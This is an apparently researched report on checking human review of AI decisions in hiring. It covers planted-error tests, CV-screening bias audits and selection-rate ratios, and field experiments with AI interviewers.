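How often reviewers agree with the AI is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor measure of how carefully they check. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. One reviewer checks carefully, one overrules 50 cases at random, and one approves everything.

| | Careful | Random | Approves everything |
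|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught (of 50) | 40 | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| Right answers overruled (of 950) | 10 | 47 or 48 | 0 |
| Agreement with the AI | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Overrides that were right | 80% | About 5% | – |

The careful and random reviewers have the same agreement rate, although the careful one catches about 16 times as many errors. To tell them apart, the organisation needs cases where it already knows the AI's answer is wrong. It can plant these cases among each reviewer's normal work and count how many errors the reviewer catches.

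If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. This shows that the reviewer misses many errors, but 50 planted errors are too few to distinguish this reviewer from a colleague who catches 25. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either way would take around 370 planted errors. A team can reach that number by pooling its reviewers' results, and the pooled rate measures the review process as a whole.

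The test should include errors in both directions, such as good applicants with low scores and poor applicants with high ones, because people treated these differently in the grading experiment. It should also include cases in which the AI is known to be right, so that a reviewer can't get a perfect score by overruling everything.

Airports have the most experience with this kind of test. Their *threat image projection* systems insert stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into images of passengers' bags, and record whether the screener reports them. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also analysed 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items. Screeners who were better at finding the artificial threats were also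 better at finding the real ones. A screener one standard deviation above average on the artificial threats had roughly one and a half times an average screener's odds of passing a covert test.

Scoring an individual reviewer reliably takes many tests. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in airport screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took an average of 125 artificial threats per screener, 0.8 took 214, and 0.9 took 481. They recommend at least 0.8 before a result has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. If 3% of the cases in a recruiter's queue are planted errors and the recruiter reviews 100 cases a day, reaching 214 would take about 14 weeks. The airport figures may not carry over to recruiters, but they suggest that 20 or 50 tests are too few to judge one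 person.

Checking whether overrides were right gives further evidence about reviewers' judgement. When an operator overrules the AI, a security team can send someone to check the scene. If a recruiter advances an applicant the software would have rejected, the employer can interview that person. If a recruiter rejects someone the software recommended, colleagues who know neither decision can reassess the application. The share of overrides that prove right should always appear next to the catch rate, because a reviewer who overrules the AI only once a year, and correctly, has a perfect override record but may still miss many errors.

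Time per case is useful mainly as a warning. A recruiter who approves a rejection in two seconds without opening the CV has not reviewed it. But more time does not guarantee better decisions, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 75% AI showed. Counting clicks or requiring notes may not help much either. Bainbridge remarked that operators who have to keep a log can write down the numbers without noticing what they are.

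Planted errors show what share of errors reviewers catch, but not how many errors the AI makes. To estimate that number, someone has to work out the right answer for a random sample of real cases, including those that went through without review. Suppose we estimate from the sample that the AI is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases, or 200 in all. If reviewers see every case and catch 40% of the errors, 120 remain. If they see only half of the errors and catch 40% of those, 160 remain.

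The organisation should repeat these tests because people's habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study in which judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits.

### Planting errors in live work

A planted error must not harm anyone if the reviewer misses it. When an airport screener reports an artificial threat, the system reveals it at once and the screener examines the bag again without the artificial image. An employer should use invented applicants, or old applications with the names removed, and should never give a real applicant a false score. Someone must be able to remove the planted case before it affects a shortlist. In security, the team can insert recorded clips into the queue, but the system has to intercept the operator's response before guards or police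 act on it. After the incident at Kenwood High School, nobody should stage a gun alert that could reach armed officers.

Tests can also distract reviewers from real dangers. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as artificial images may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no test image. They recommend continuing covert tests with real items, which also check the searches that follow an alert. For a similar test in a security control room, a colleague could try to enter through a side door, with a supervisor ready to call off the response.

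Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to keep operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Airports largely avoid this problem by planting threats rather than scanner faults. An employer that plants wrong scores imitates software faults, which could teach recruiters to overrule correct scores. It can reduce this risk by planting few errors, telling recruiters afterwards which ones were tests, and reporting the software's real error rate separately.

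Artificial errors can also be too easy to spot. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one test image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The effect on scores was small. They estimate that without these misaligned images, screeners would have missed 12.8% of threats instead of 11.7%.

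A bigger problem may be that reviewers come to recognise the planted errors. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners detected a growing share of the artificial threats over the four years. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. An employer or security team could base its planted errors on mistakes the AI has made, since appeals and random checks will keep revealing new ones.

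Staff should know that tests take place, as the screeners at the airport did, but not when. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results, which gives staff a reason to concentrate on spotting tests. Using the results first to correct the caseload, the display or the training is fairer, because a low catch rate across a whole team probably reflects how the organisation designed the job.

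## Screening and ranking job applicants

Most applicants leave the hiring process at screening. At the large US company that Li and colleagues studied, an automated CV screen rejected the majority of applicants, according to MIT Sloan. Planted errors can show how well recruiters review the applications they see, but the larger problem in screening is the applications that never reach them.

### How software scores an application

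Some rankers compare texts. An *embedding* model converts the job advertisement and each CV into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software treats the two lists, *a* and *b*, as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in exactly the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The software sorts applicants by this score and shows the recruiter the top of the list. This is fast because the software converts each CV to a vector only once, but a CV can score well just by resembling the advertisement.

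Jobindex, the Danish job portal, uses a *cross-encoder*, a model that processes the job advertisement and the CV together. Kaya and Bogers explain that the company trained it on feedback from people its recruiters had contacted about jobs. It therefore learned which candidates respond well when recruiters contact them, and some of those candidates may not be the best qualified. Zhao and Wei find similar problems across recruitment AI. Clicks and applications partly reflect who was qualified, but they also reflect what people wanted and which jobs the software showed them.

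A general-purpose language model can screen applicants without special training. The employer gives it the job description, the application and instructions, such as to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) has the model give a final judgement and separate scores for content, structure and language. The structure and language scores may reward people who write good CVs more than people who would do the job well. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) had a model assess freelancers one at a time and rank them in groups of three.

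### How accurate the scores are

There is little evidence on how often language models pick the right applicants. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that researchers lack large collections of CVs that have a known correct ranking and did not appear in the models' training data.

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites a study of 736 real applicants in which GPT-4's scores correlated only weakly with recruiters' judgements. This suggests that an employer cannot simply replace recruiters with GPT-4, or the reverse, but it does not show which is better. Models also disagree with one another. In *AutoScreen-FW*, three language models reached different final judgements on 39% of CVs, so at least one must have been wrong about each of those. Part of the difficulty is the CVs themselves, which *Better Together* describes as relatively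 weak signals in early-career technical hiring.

An employer can run a useful test of a CV-scoring tool without knowing which applicants are best. The employer takes 200 CVs that meet the job's requirements, deletes an essential qualification from a copy of each, and checks that the score falls. The employer then changes something irrelevant, such as the order of the hobbies, and checks that the score stays the same.

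The best evidence that software can select better than people comes from algorithms trained on the outcomes of earlier applicants. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) reports a field experiment in white-collar hiring in which candidates selected by such an algorithm were more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer than those selected by people, and were more productive once hired.

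Cowgill also explains that an algorithm can avoid repeating the prejudices in its training data if the recruiters who made the past decisions were inconsistent. Inconsistency makes experts worse than formulas at prediction, but it makes their past decisions more useful for training. Suppose recruiters dislike applicants from little-known universities. If they reject every one, the company has no record of how such people perform, and the algorithm learns to reject them too. If they let a few through, the records show how those few did, and the algorithm can learn that the prejudice was mistaken.

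Once software takes over the screening, it applies the same rule every time, so these accidental exceptions stop. The exploration algorithm that Li and colleagues designed makes exceptions on purpose by raising an applicant's score when its prediction is uncertain, which tends to help people from groups the company has seldom interviewed. By their estimates, it still chose applicants far better than the recruiters did, though not quite as well as a conventional algorithm. In a simulation, exploration also helped the software learn when applicant quality changed over time.

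Neither study tested a general-purpose language model that reads CVs without any data on outcomes, so an employer that buys one cannot assume it will bring the same improvement.

### Bias by name, race and gender

Researchers often test for bias by giving software two copies of the same application under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 language models this way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly* (2026), using 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, recommended applicants with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Gao and colleagues put the gap among human employers slightly lower, at 1.6 points, using data from a field experiment with 108 companies and adjusting for employer and occupation.

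Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names over White names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. The 2023 model favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

A small average gap can hide many arbitrary decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, chose only one of the two applicants for a phone interview in 15% of pairs, although the applicants differed only in name. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving an average gap of 3 points.

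Other tests have found different patterns. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* found that leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage, which separate tests of race and gender could miss. For *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, with the same work history, education and skills, and asked five models to estimate salaries. All five gave higher estimates on average for the male versions, by between 1% and 2.8%.

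Where Keita and colleagues could detect an effect of names, titles and pronouns, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of that gap. The male versions also used words such as "decisive", and the female versions used words such as "empathetic". If real applicants describe themselves in similar ways, hiding their names will leave much of the gap in place.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compared the results when models rated applications with the results when they ranked them. According to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026), none of the 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and medicine showed clear bias after correction for the number of tests. The choice between rating and ranking affected the results about as much as the names did.

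An employer therefore cannot learn from a published audit whether its own screening is fair. It needs to test the model it will use, with its own instructions and job descriptions, and test again whenever the vendor changes the model. Vendors also have reason to test, since a US judge ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated.

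Models may also favour text they wrote themselves. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested this with 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common, and found that the preference can distort how models evaluate candidates. An applicant's chances could then depend on whether they used the same chatbot as the employer. A recruiter who sees only the score could not detect this, and neither could a test that changes only the names. To check for it, the employer could have its screening model rewrite a sample of old CVs without changing any facts, and see whether their scores rise.

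### The selection-rate ratio and the four-fifths rule

The *selection-rate ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by another's. If a screen passes 100 of 400 men and 35 of 200 women, the rates are 25% and 17.5%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 17.5 / 25, or 0.70. Under the *four-fifths rule* in US guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

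The four-fifths rule is only a rough guide. If a screen passes two of ten men and one of ten women, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.5, but the difference could easily be chance. A ratio above 0.8 can also hide a serious problem. If a filter passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, yet the filter rejects women five times as often as men. Small differences also build up over several stages, so a ratio of 0.85 at screening and again at interview gives 0.72 overall. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software picked the best people in either group.

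The rule's legal standing is now uncertain. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of employment law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, has sent a proposal to withdraw them to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the commission's published plan was to finish in November 2026, with the change taking effect in January 2027. But the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that employers can still face claims over practices that affect groups unequally, because the June opinion does not have the force of law. The ratio will still be a quick way to find a screen that needs a closer look, even if the guidelines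 are withdrawn.

### Whether recruiters correct a biased ranking

Many employers rely on people to catch bias in the software. In a survey cited by the University of Washington, 80% of organisations that used AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such review works and found that people followed a biased AI about 90% of the time.

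The researchers recruited 528 people online in the United States. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White men, and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men. These four were equally qualified. The fifth candidate was unqualified, which helped to disguise the study's purpose and showed which participants were not paying attention. Anyone who did not choose the fifth candidate had to favour one group by picking two people from it and only one from the other.

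Participants first chose without AI, then with recommendations that the researchers had written to imitate AI with different amounts of bias. This produced 1,526 usable scenarios. The table shows the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants chose more White candidates |
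|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants made balanced choices without AI and when its recommendations were balanced. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched that bias almost exactly. They resisted only severe bias, and only slightly. For low-status jobs, they followed severely biased recommendations about 85% of the time.

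Doubting the AI did little to protect people from its bias. When it was severely biased against White candidates, even people who rated its recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour those candidates for high-status jobs. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

Participants also took an *implicit association test*, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly someone connects, for example, a racial group with high status. Those who took it before the screening task selected candidates who did not fit the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs, 13% more often. This result is tentative because, although task order had a statistically significant effect that depended on the status of the job, none of the individual comparisons was significant. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices, so a simpler reminder about stereotypes might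 work as well.

The four main candidates in the experiment were equally good, so participants could easily follow a biased recommendation without choosing a worse candidate. The results show that a biased recommendation can determine which of several similar applicants recruiters choose, but they don't show that recruiters would accept a clearly weaker applicant on the AI's advice.

Kaya and Bogers found a more encouraging result among professional recruiters. They analysed 58,765 jobs at Jobindex between April 2023 and July 2025, and compared the shares of women and men in the CV database whom recruiters contacted. To assess the software alone, they calculated what those shares would have been if Jobindex had contacted the same number of people from the top of the software's list.

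| Who chose the candidates | Women-to-men selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the software's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list first | 0.854 |
| – people they chose from the list | 0.791 |
| – people they found in their own later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters who chose from the list picked a more balanced group than the software would have, but a less balanced one than recruiters who had skipped the list. Most of the improvement came from the searches recruiters ran afterwards. Kaya and Bogers think that seeing the list influenced those searches, but could not show how.

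The types of job may also explain part of the improvement, because recruiters decided for each job whether to use the list. The software's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710 on the jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 on the jobs where they skipped it. The software was the same for all jobs, so the jobs account for a difference of about 0.03, not much smaller than the 0.041 difference between recruiters who used the list and those who did not.

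The ratios also compare all women in the database with all men, whatever their occupation, so a large number of vacancies for electricians could lower the ratios even without bias. But women were under-represented within most occupations too. In childcare, where women had 64% of the CVs, the ratio was 0.73. One of the two authors works for Jobindex. The company does not know who got the jobs, so the study measures the gender balance of the choices, not their quality.

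Several differences could explain why Jobindex's recruiters reduced the software's bias while the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment mostly copied it. Jobindex hides names, photographs, dates of birth and gender from its recruiters, while the experiment's participants saw names and affiliations, such as being treasurer of an Asian student union. The experiment tested racial bias using deliberately biased recommendations, while the Jobindex study measured gender bias in software that was in real use. The recruiters could also search beyond the software's list, while the participants had only five people to choose from. When recruiters did choose from the list, the software's bias seems to have influenced them as well. No study has changed these conditions one at a time, so the freedom to search is a plausible but unproven explanation.

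People who follow software closely can also become fairer if the software is fair. In a field experiment, the economist Mallory Avery and her co-authors found that showing evaluators the applicants' AI scores closed a gender gap in assessments that otherwise disadvantaged women. An employer may therefore achieve more by testing and correcting the software than by telling recruiters to watch for its bias.

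### The rejections nobody reads

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and 100 of them are qualified. The AI passes 100 applicants to a recruiter, and 60 of them are qualified.

| | Qualified | Not qualified | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by the AI | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Rejected by the AI | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A perfect reviewer of the 100 applications would remove the 40 unqualified applicants and keep all 60 qualified ones. The employer would still lose the other 40 qualified applicants, because the AI rejected them before the reviewer could see them. A real reviewer would lose more qualified applicants, especially one who paid as little attention as some of Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

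The employer can detect these losses by reading a random sample of the rejected applications. A sample of 90 would contain about four qualified people on average, with just over a 1% chance of containing none. At three minutes each, reading the sample would take four and a half hours, compared with 45 hours for all 900.

If the recruiter finds four qualified people in the sample, the best estimate is that the AI rejected 40 qualified people in total, but the true number could be from about 15 to 100. The employer can narrow this range by combining results from similar vacancies. If samples from ten such vacancies contained 40 qualified people in total, the AI probably rejected an average of between 30 and 54 qualified people per vacancy.

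Reading a random sample measures the losses well but recovers good applicants slowly. If the ranking works at all, more of them will be just below the threshold. If 15 of the 40 are among the next 90 names on the list, reading those 90 would recover all 15 in the same four and a half hours. However, it would not show whether the software ranks a whole group near the bottom, such as people whose previous employers used unusual job titles. An employer with time for 90 extra applications could read 45 from just below the threshold and 45 chosen at random from the rest.

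Human oversight therefore matters most at the point where applications stop reaching a person. Before the screen runs, someone who knows the job should check every strict requirement, because a badly chosen one can remove applicants however strong they are otherwise. Afterwards, a recruiter needs the means to search rejected applications and the authority to reopen them. If three of the four qualified people in the sample had taken a career break, the recruiter could search the other 810 rejected applications for career breaks, and the employer could correct the software before the next vacancy.

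## Interviewing applicants and making the final choice

Screening software can only score what applicants have written about themselves. Interviews produce new information, but each one used to take a recruiter's time. AI can now conduct them, so an employer can interview many more people. Someone still has to judge the answers and choose whom to hire.

### How an AI interviewer works

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Better Together*) describes an AI interviewer run by micro1, a recruitment company. The software uses the job description to list the skills the job needs, then prepares an opening question for each. It adapts its follow-up questions to each answer, to find out how well the candidate understands the subject and has used it in practice. The interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes and includes a short coding task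 for technical jobs.

An automated spoken interview combines three systems. Speech recognition turns the candidate's answer into text, a language model writes the next question, and a speech generator turns that question into audio. If speech recognition gets a word wrong, the mistake can affect both the next question and the transcript.

A language model then scores the transcript. The micro1 report rates each skill on a four-step scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". It also gives an overall score out of 100 and an automated proctoring score meant to catch cheating. The report links to the video and the full transcript, but recruiters seldom open them. A recruiter who sees only the ratings cannot tell whether a low one reflects a weak answer, a misheard word or a question that never came up.

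*When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) points out that a candidate may have an ability that an incomplete answer doesn't show. The system it tests can therefore withhold a rating. Adding a check for unstable ratings reduced the share of competencies the system rated from 92.6% to 85.2%, and its disagreement with reference ratings from 4.5% to 3.8%. But only one of the eleven extra ratings it withheld had disagreed with the references, and a reviewer would have had to check all eleven to find it. AI also helped prepare the references, so agreement with them does not prove a rating was right.

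### AI and human interviewers in the Philippines

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI interviews. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large US and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 13,557 of these to an interview with a human recruiter and 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent, and let applicants choose between the two for the other 13,396.

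Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language test and an analytical test. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer, so the experiment tested automated information gathering rather than automated selection.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
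|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

Jabarian and Henkel listed these outcomes in *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025) before the experiment began, so they did not choose them based on the results.

Of those who accepted an offer after an AI interview, 73% started the job and 60% were still employed after a month, compared with 69% and 57% after a human interview. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the productivity of the workers hired did not decline. If recruiters had made more offers only because they were more lenient towards people they had not interviewed themselves, the people they hired should have done worse.

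The researchers attribute the improvement to less variation between interviews. The AI covered at least ten topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. Recruiters also ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant did not meet a requirement, compared with about 7% for the AI. With dozens of recruiters, two similar applicants can look different only because one recruiter asked about experience and another forgot. The AI asked questions more consistently but could still respond to what each applicant said.

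This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. Recruiters in the human group judged applicants they had interviewed themselves, while recruiters in the AI group judged interviews they had not conducted. Separating interviewing from judging may have changed their decisions, regardless of whether a person or an AI asked the questions. An employer could test this by having one recruiter conduct interviews and another judge the recordings.

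Automated interviews also had drawbacks. The voice agent had technical problems in 7% of interviews, and another 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. Among remote applicants who went on to start work, the AI interview took place sooner after the application, but the median time from interview to decision was 6.7 days, against 2.6 days when a recruiter did the interview. The whole process took a median of 22 days with AI and 19 without, a difference that could be due to chance. If a firm automates its interviews without giving recruiters time to review them, it may only move the delay from before the interview to after it.

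The firm had no role in the analysis. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as its chief AI economist, along with a five-year research partnership.

### Whether the AI's report improves the shortlist

PSG already interviewed most applicants, but many employers interview only a few, whom they select based on their CVs. Aka and colleagues tested whether having AI interview applicants before this selection would lead to a better shortlist.

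In their first experiment, 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly divided them between recruiters who saw the AI's report and recruiters who saw only the CV and a score based on its keywords. The recruiters shortlisted 140 people, and hiring managers interviewed the 108 who attended, without knowing which group each candidate came from. If the 32 who did not attend are counted as failures, 46% of the candidates chosen with the report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it.

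The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could be from about 1 to 34 points. Each recruiter also worked either always with the report or always without it, so part of the difference may reflect differences in skill between the two groups of recruiters.

The report seems to have helped because the CV scores barely distinguished the strongest candidates. Recruiters who saw it chose people with slightly lower CV scores, but more than twice as many of these people were rated at least "Mid-level" in every skill. The report also exposed exaggeration in the second experiment, where 21% of the people who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their CV that the AI rated "Not Familiar". An independent developer checked 180 of the AI's ratings and agreed with 96% of them about whether the candidate had shown any skill. In the other seven,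 the developer was stricter than the AI.

The second experiment used the AI interview in a real hiring process for a junior software job. Of 34,493 applicants, about three-quarters were randomly invited to an AI interview, and the rest went straight to a recruiter. Each group produced 35 finalists. Again counting those who did not attend as failures, the pass rate was 54% in the AI group and 34% in the other, a difference of 20 points with a standard error of 11.8. The 95% confidence interval runs from about -3 to 43 points, so the difference could still be due to chance. Aka and colleagues also estimate that up to 4.5 points of the difference could come from the AI group's larger pool of applicants.

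Neither experiment measured how well anyone did the job, and two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with micro1. The benefit may also be smaller for experienced candidates. In the company's past data, a statistical model without the AI ratings had a 62% chance of ranking a junior candidate who passed the final interview above one who failed. Adding the ratings raised this to 79%. For other candidates, the ratings raised it only from 78% to 86%, presumably because a longer career makes a CV more informative.

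### Who drops out

Three-quarters of the people invited to an AI interview in the second micro1 experiment did not finish it. Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 53 hours for each hour recruiters saved. Most employers never see this time because applicants are the ones who spend it.

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) measured how much the interview format matters. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned the 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Some only had to confirm that they were still interested, and some had to book a live online interview with a person. Most had to record answers to five set questions without an interviewer, with one minute to practise each question and two minutes to answer it.

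| Next step | Applicants who completed it | Those with a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm interest | 85% | 87% |
| Live interview with a person | 68% | 67% |
| Recorded interview | 40% | 41% |

Recorded interviews deterred well-qualified people about as much as everyone else. Men and women were equally likely to confirm their interest, but women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. In a separate experiment, people associated recorded interviews with more competition and less fairness.

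Applicants seemed to object to the recording more than to the AI. Completion rates differed by only 3 points between applicants who had read that AI would assess their answers and those who had read that a person would, and this difference could be chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered the completion rate by 6 points. The result for live interviews is less precise because only 94 people were in that group.

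In the Philippines, 78% of applicants who chose between an AI and a human interviewer picked the AI. It could hold a conversation, and applicants could talk to it whenever suited them, including straight after the invitation. Those who answered a survey rated the AI and human interviews about equally fair, though they found the AI less natural. Of those interviewed by AI, 3.3% felt they had faced gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. But only 14% of those invited to the survey completed it, and people who disliked the process may have been less likely to reply.

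Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* reports further research with the same firm, which found that offering this choice benefits employers and highly skilled applicants but disadvantages less experienced ones.

Applicants may also withdraw if they doubt an employer's right to make decisions the way it does. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,919 people, found that those who thought an employer had less right to decide in a particular way were more inclined to withdraw (a correlation of -0.46), though this does not show that one caused the other.

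Dropping out of an AI interview is not good evidence that an applicant would have done badly. Aka and colleagues found no clear link between dropping out and a candidate's predicted chance of passing, after accounting for the CV and other characteristics. People who completed the interview and failed were more likely to report a new job five months later than people who never completed it (21% compared with 16%), which suggests that those who failed were searching harder. To measure what it loses when applicants drop out, an employer can send a random sample of applicants to a recruiter without requiring the AI interview.

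### How AI and human assessors differ

After the recorded interviews, Avery and colleagues had an AI tool and professional recruiters score the same 1,019 applicants on the same criteria. The AI scored women and applicants from under-represented racial minorities higher than the recruiters did, while the recruiters gave higher scores to men and to White and Asian applicants. Using the AI's scores to make a shortlist raised the share of women by over 10 percentage points and the share of minority applicants by over 7 points.

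The researchers then looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later to see whether they had found a new job or role, moved from unemployment into work, or held a senior position. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as predictive of these outcomes as the recruiters' scores. The recruiters' scores changed with the time of day and were bunched together. Their score for an applicant's first answer also influenced their scores for later ones, while the AI scored each answer more independently. Recruiters could reduce this influence by scoring every applicant's first answer before moving on to the second.

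The comparison has two weaknesses. The AI scored only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to recordings. Part of the difference may come from the format, because recruiters who read transcripts might be less influenced by voices and faces. The outcomes also depended on other employers' choices. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform, so some applicants may have found jobs because its AI scored them highly again. That would make the AI look better at recognising good workers than it is.

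### When a manager should overrule the score

When making the final choice, an employer may have test results, interview ratings and an AI's report on each finalist. A formula usually combines this evidence better than a manager does, but the manager often sees the formula's score and decides whether to follow it.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied managers who could overrule a job test's score. According to Aka and colleagues, managers who did so hired people who stayed for less time than those the test would have selected. If the managers had mostly been acting on good information that the test lacked, their hires should have stayed longer. But length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, and an average does not show that every override was wrong.

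Suppose the score gives candidate A a 70% chance of staying for a year and candidate B a 60% chance. A manager who prefers B needs evidence strong enough to close the 10-point gap. If A mentions plans to move abroad in the spring, that could be enough. Enjoying the conversation with B more is probably not enough, especially if the score already includes an interview rating, because the manager would then be counting the same impression twice.

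A manager can most easily justify overriding an AI's score by naming a job-relevant fact that the score leaves out and that someone else could check. The manager should write that fact down before making the offer. A manager may also need to override a score because the AI misheard an answer or skipped a topic. The employer should then correct the scores of all applicants the fault affected.

Recruiters in the Philippines relied about half as much on their own rating of the interview when deciding on an offer if AI had conducted it as they did if they had conducted it themselves, and they relied more on the language test. The drop in reliance on the interview rating was smaller with statistical controls. The recruiters may have been sensibly cautious about an interview they had only heard, or they may have ignored useful evidence, but the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

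Automating the interview also did not make the recruiters agree. Those who made more offers than their colleagues after human interviews also made more after AI interviews, with a correlation of 0.87. Some of the difference may come from the jobs and regions they covered. But if similar applicants have different chances depending on who reviews them, a better interviewer cannot fix that.

An employer can check whether overrides help by comparing the later performance of people hired against the score with that of people hired in line with it, but this leaves out the candidates managers rejected. When two finalists are nearly tied and the manager prefers the lower-scoring one, the employer could choose between them at random. After enough such cases, it would know whether the managers' picks or the higher-scoring finalists turned out to be better hires.

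### Disabled applicants

An AI interview can measure a disability instead of the ability to do the job. A candidate who stammers may run out of time in a two-minute recording. Speech recognition may garble the transcript of someone whose speech is affected by a stroke, and a deaf candidate may not be able to use a voice interview. Fluent speech is a fair requirement for telephone work, but much less so for data engineering. Guler and Zhu's 2026 review of disability and AI hiring, which Zhao and Wei cite, also discusses the difficult choice of whether to disclose a disability.

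The employer should offer adjustments in the invitation, before the AI can record a failure, and have someone available to arrange them. Adjustments could include extra time, written questions or an interview with a person. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian says that applicants interviewed by AI in the Philippines did not speak to a human before the hiring decision.

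Asking for an adjustment should not affect a candidate's result. The people who judge the interview do not need to know why a candidate had a human interviewer, and software should not treat a request for an adjustment as a failure to complete the interview. The employer can also ask disabled people to test the system before using it, and compare its transcripts with the recordings. The employer should check error rates separately for different kinds of speech, because an average could hide a serious problem for a small group.

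### Candidates who use AI to answer

Candidates can use AI too, for example by reading out answers a chatbot writes during the interview. Follow-up questions make a script harder to prepare, but a fast chatbot can answer those as well. None of the four field experiments measured how many candidates used AI this way. In the first micro1 experiment, candidates chosen with the AI's report did better in a later interview with a person, so cheating had not made the report useless at that time.

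Proctoring software may catch some of these candidates, but it also raises false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates use a chatbot against the rules, and the software flags 80 of them along with 5% of the other 900. It flags 125 people, of whom 45 (36%) have done nothing wrong. A candidate may look away from the screen to think or read their own notes, or because of a disability. In the second micro1 experiment, a candidate with a proctoring score below 70% could not receive a pass label, although recruiters could still choose them.

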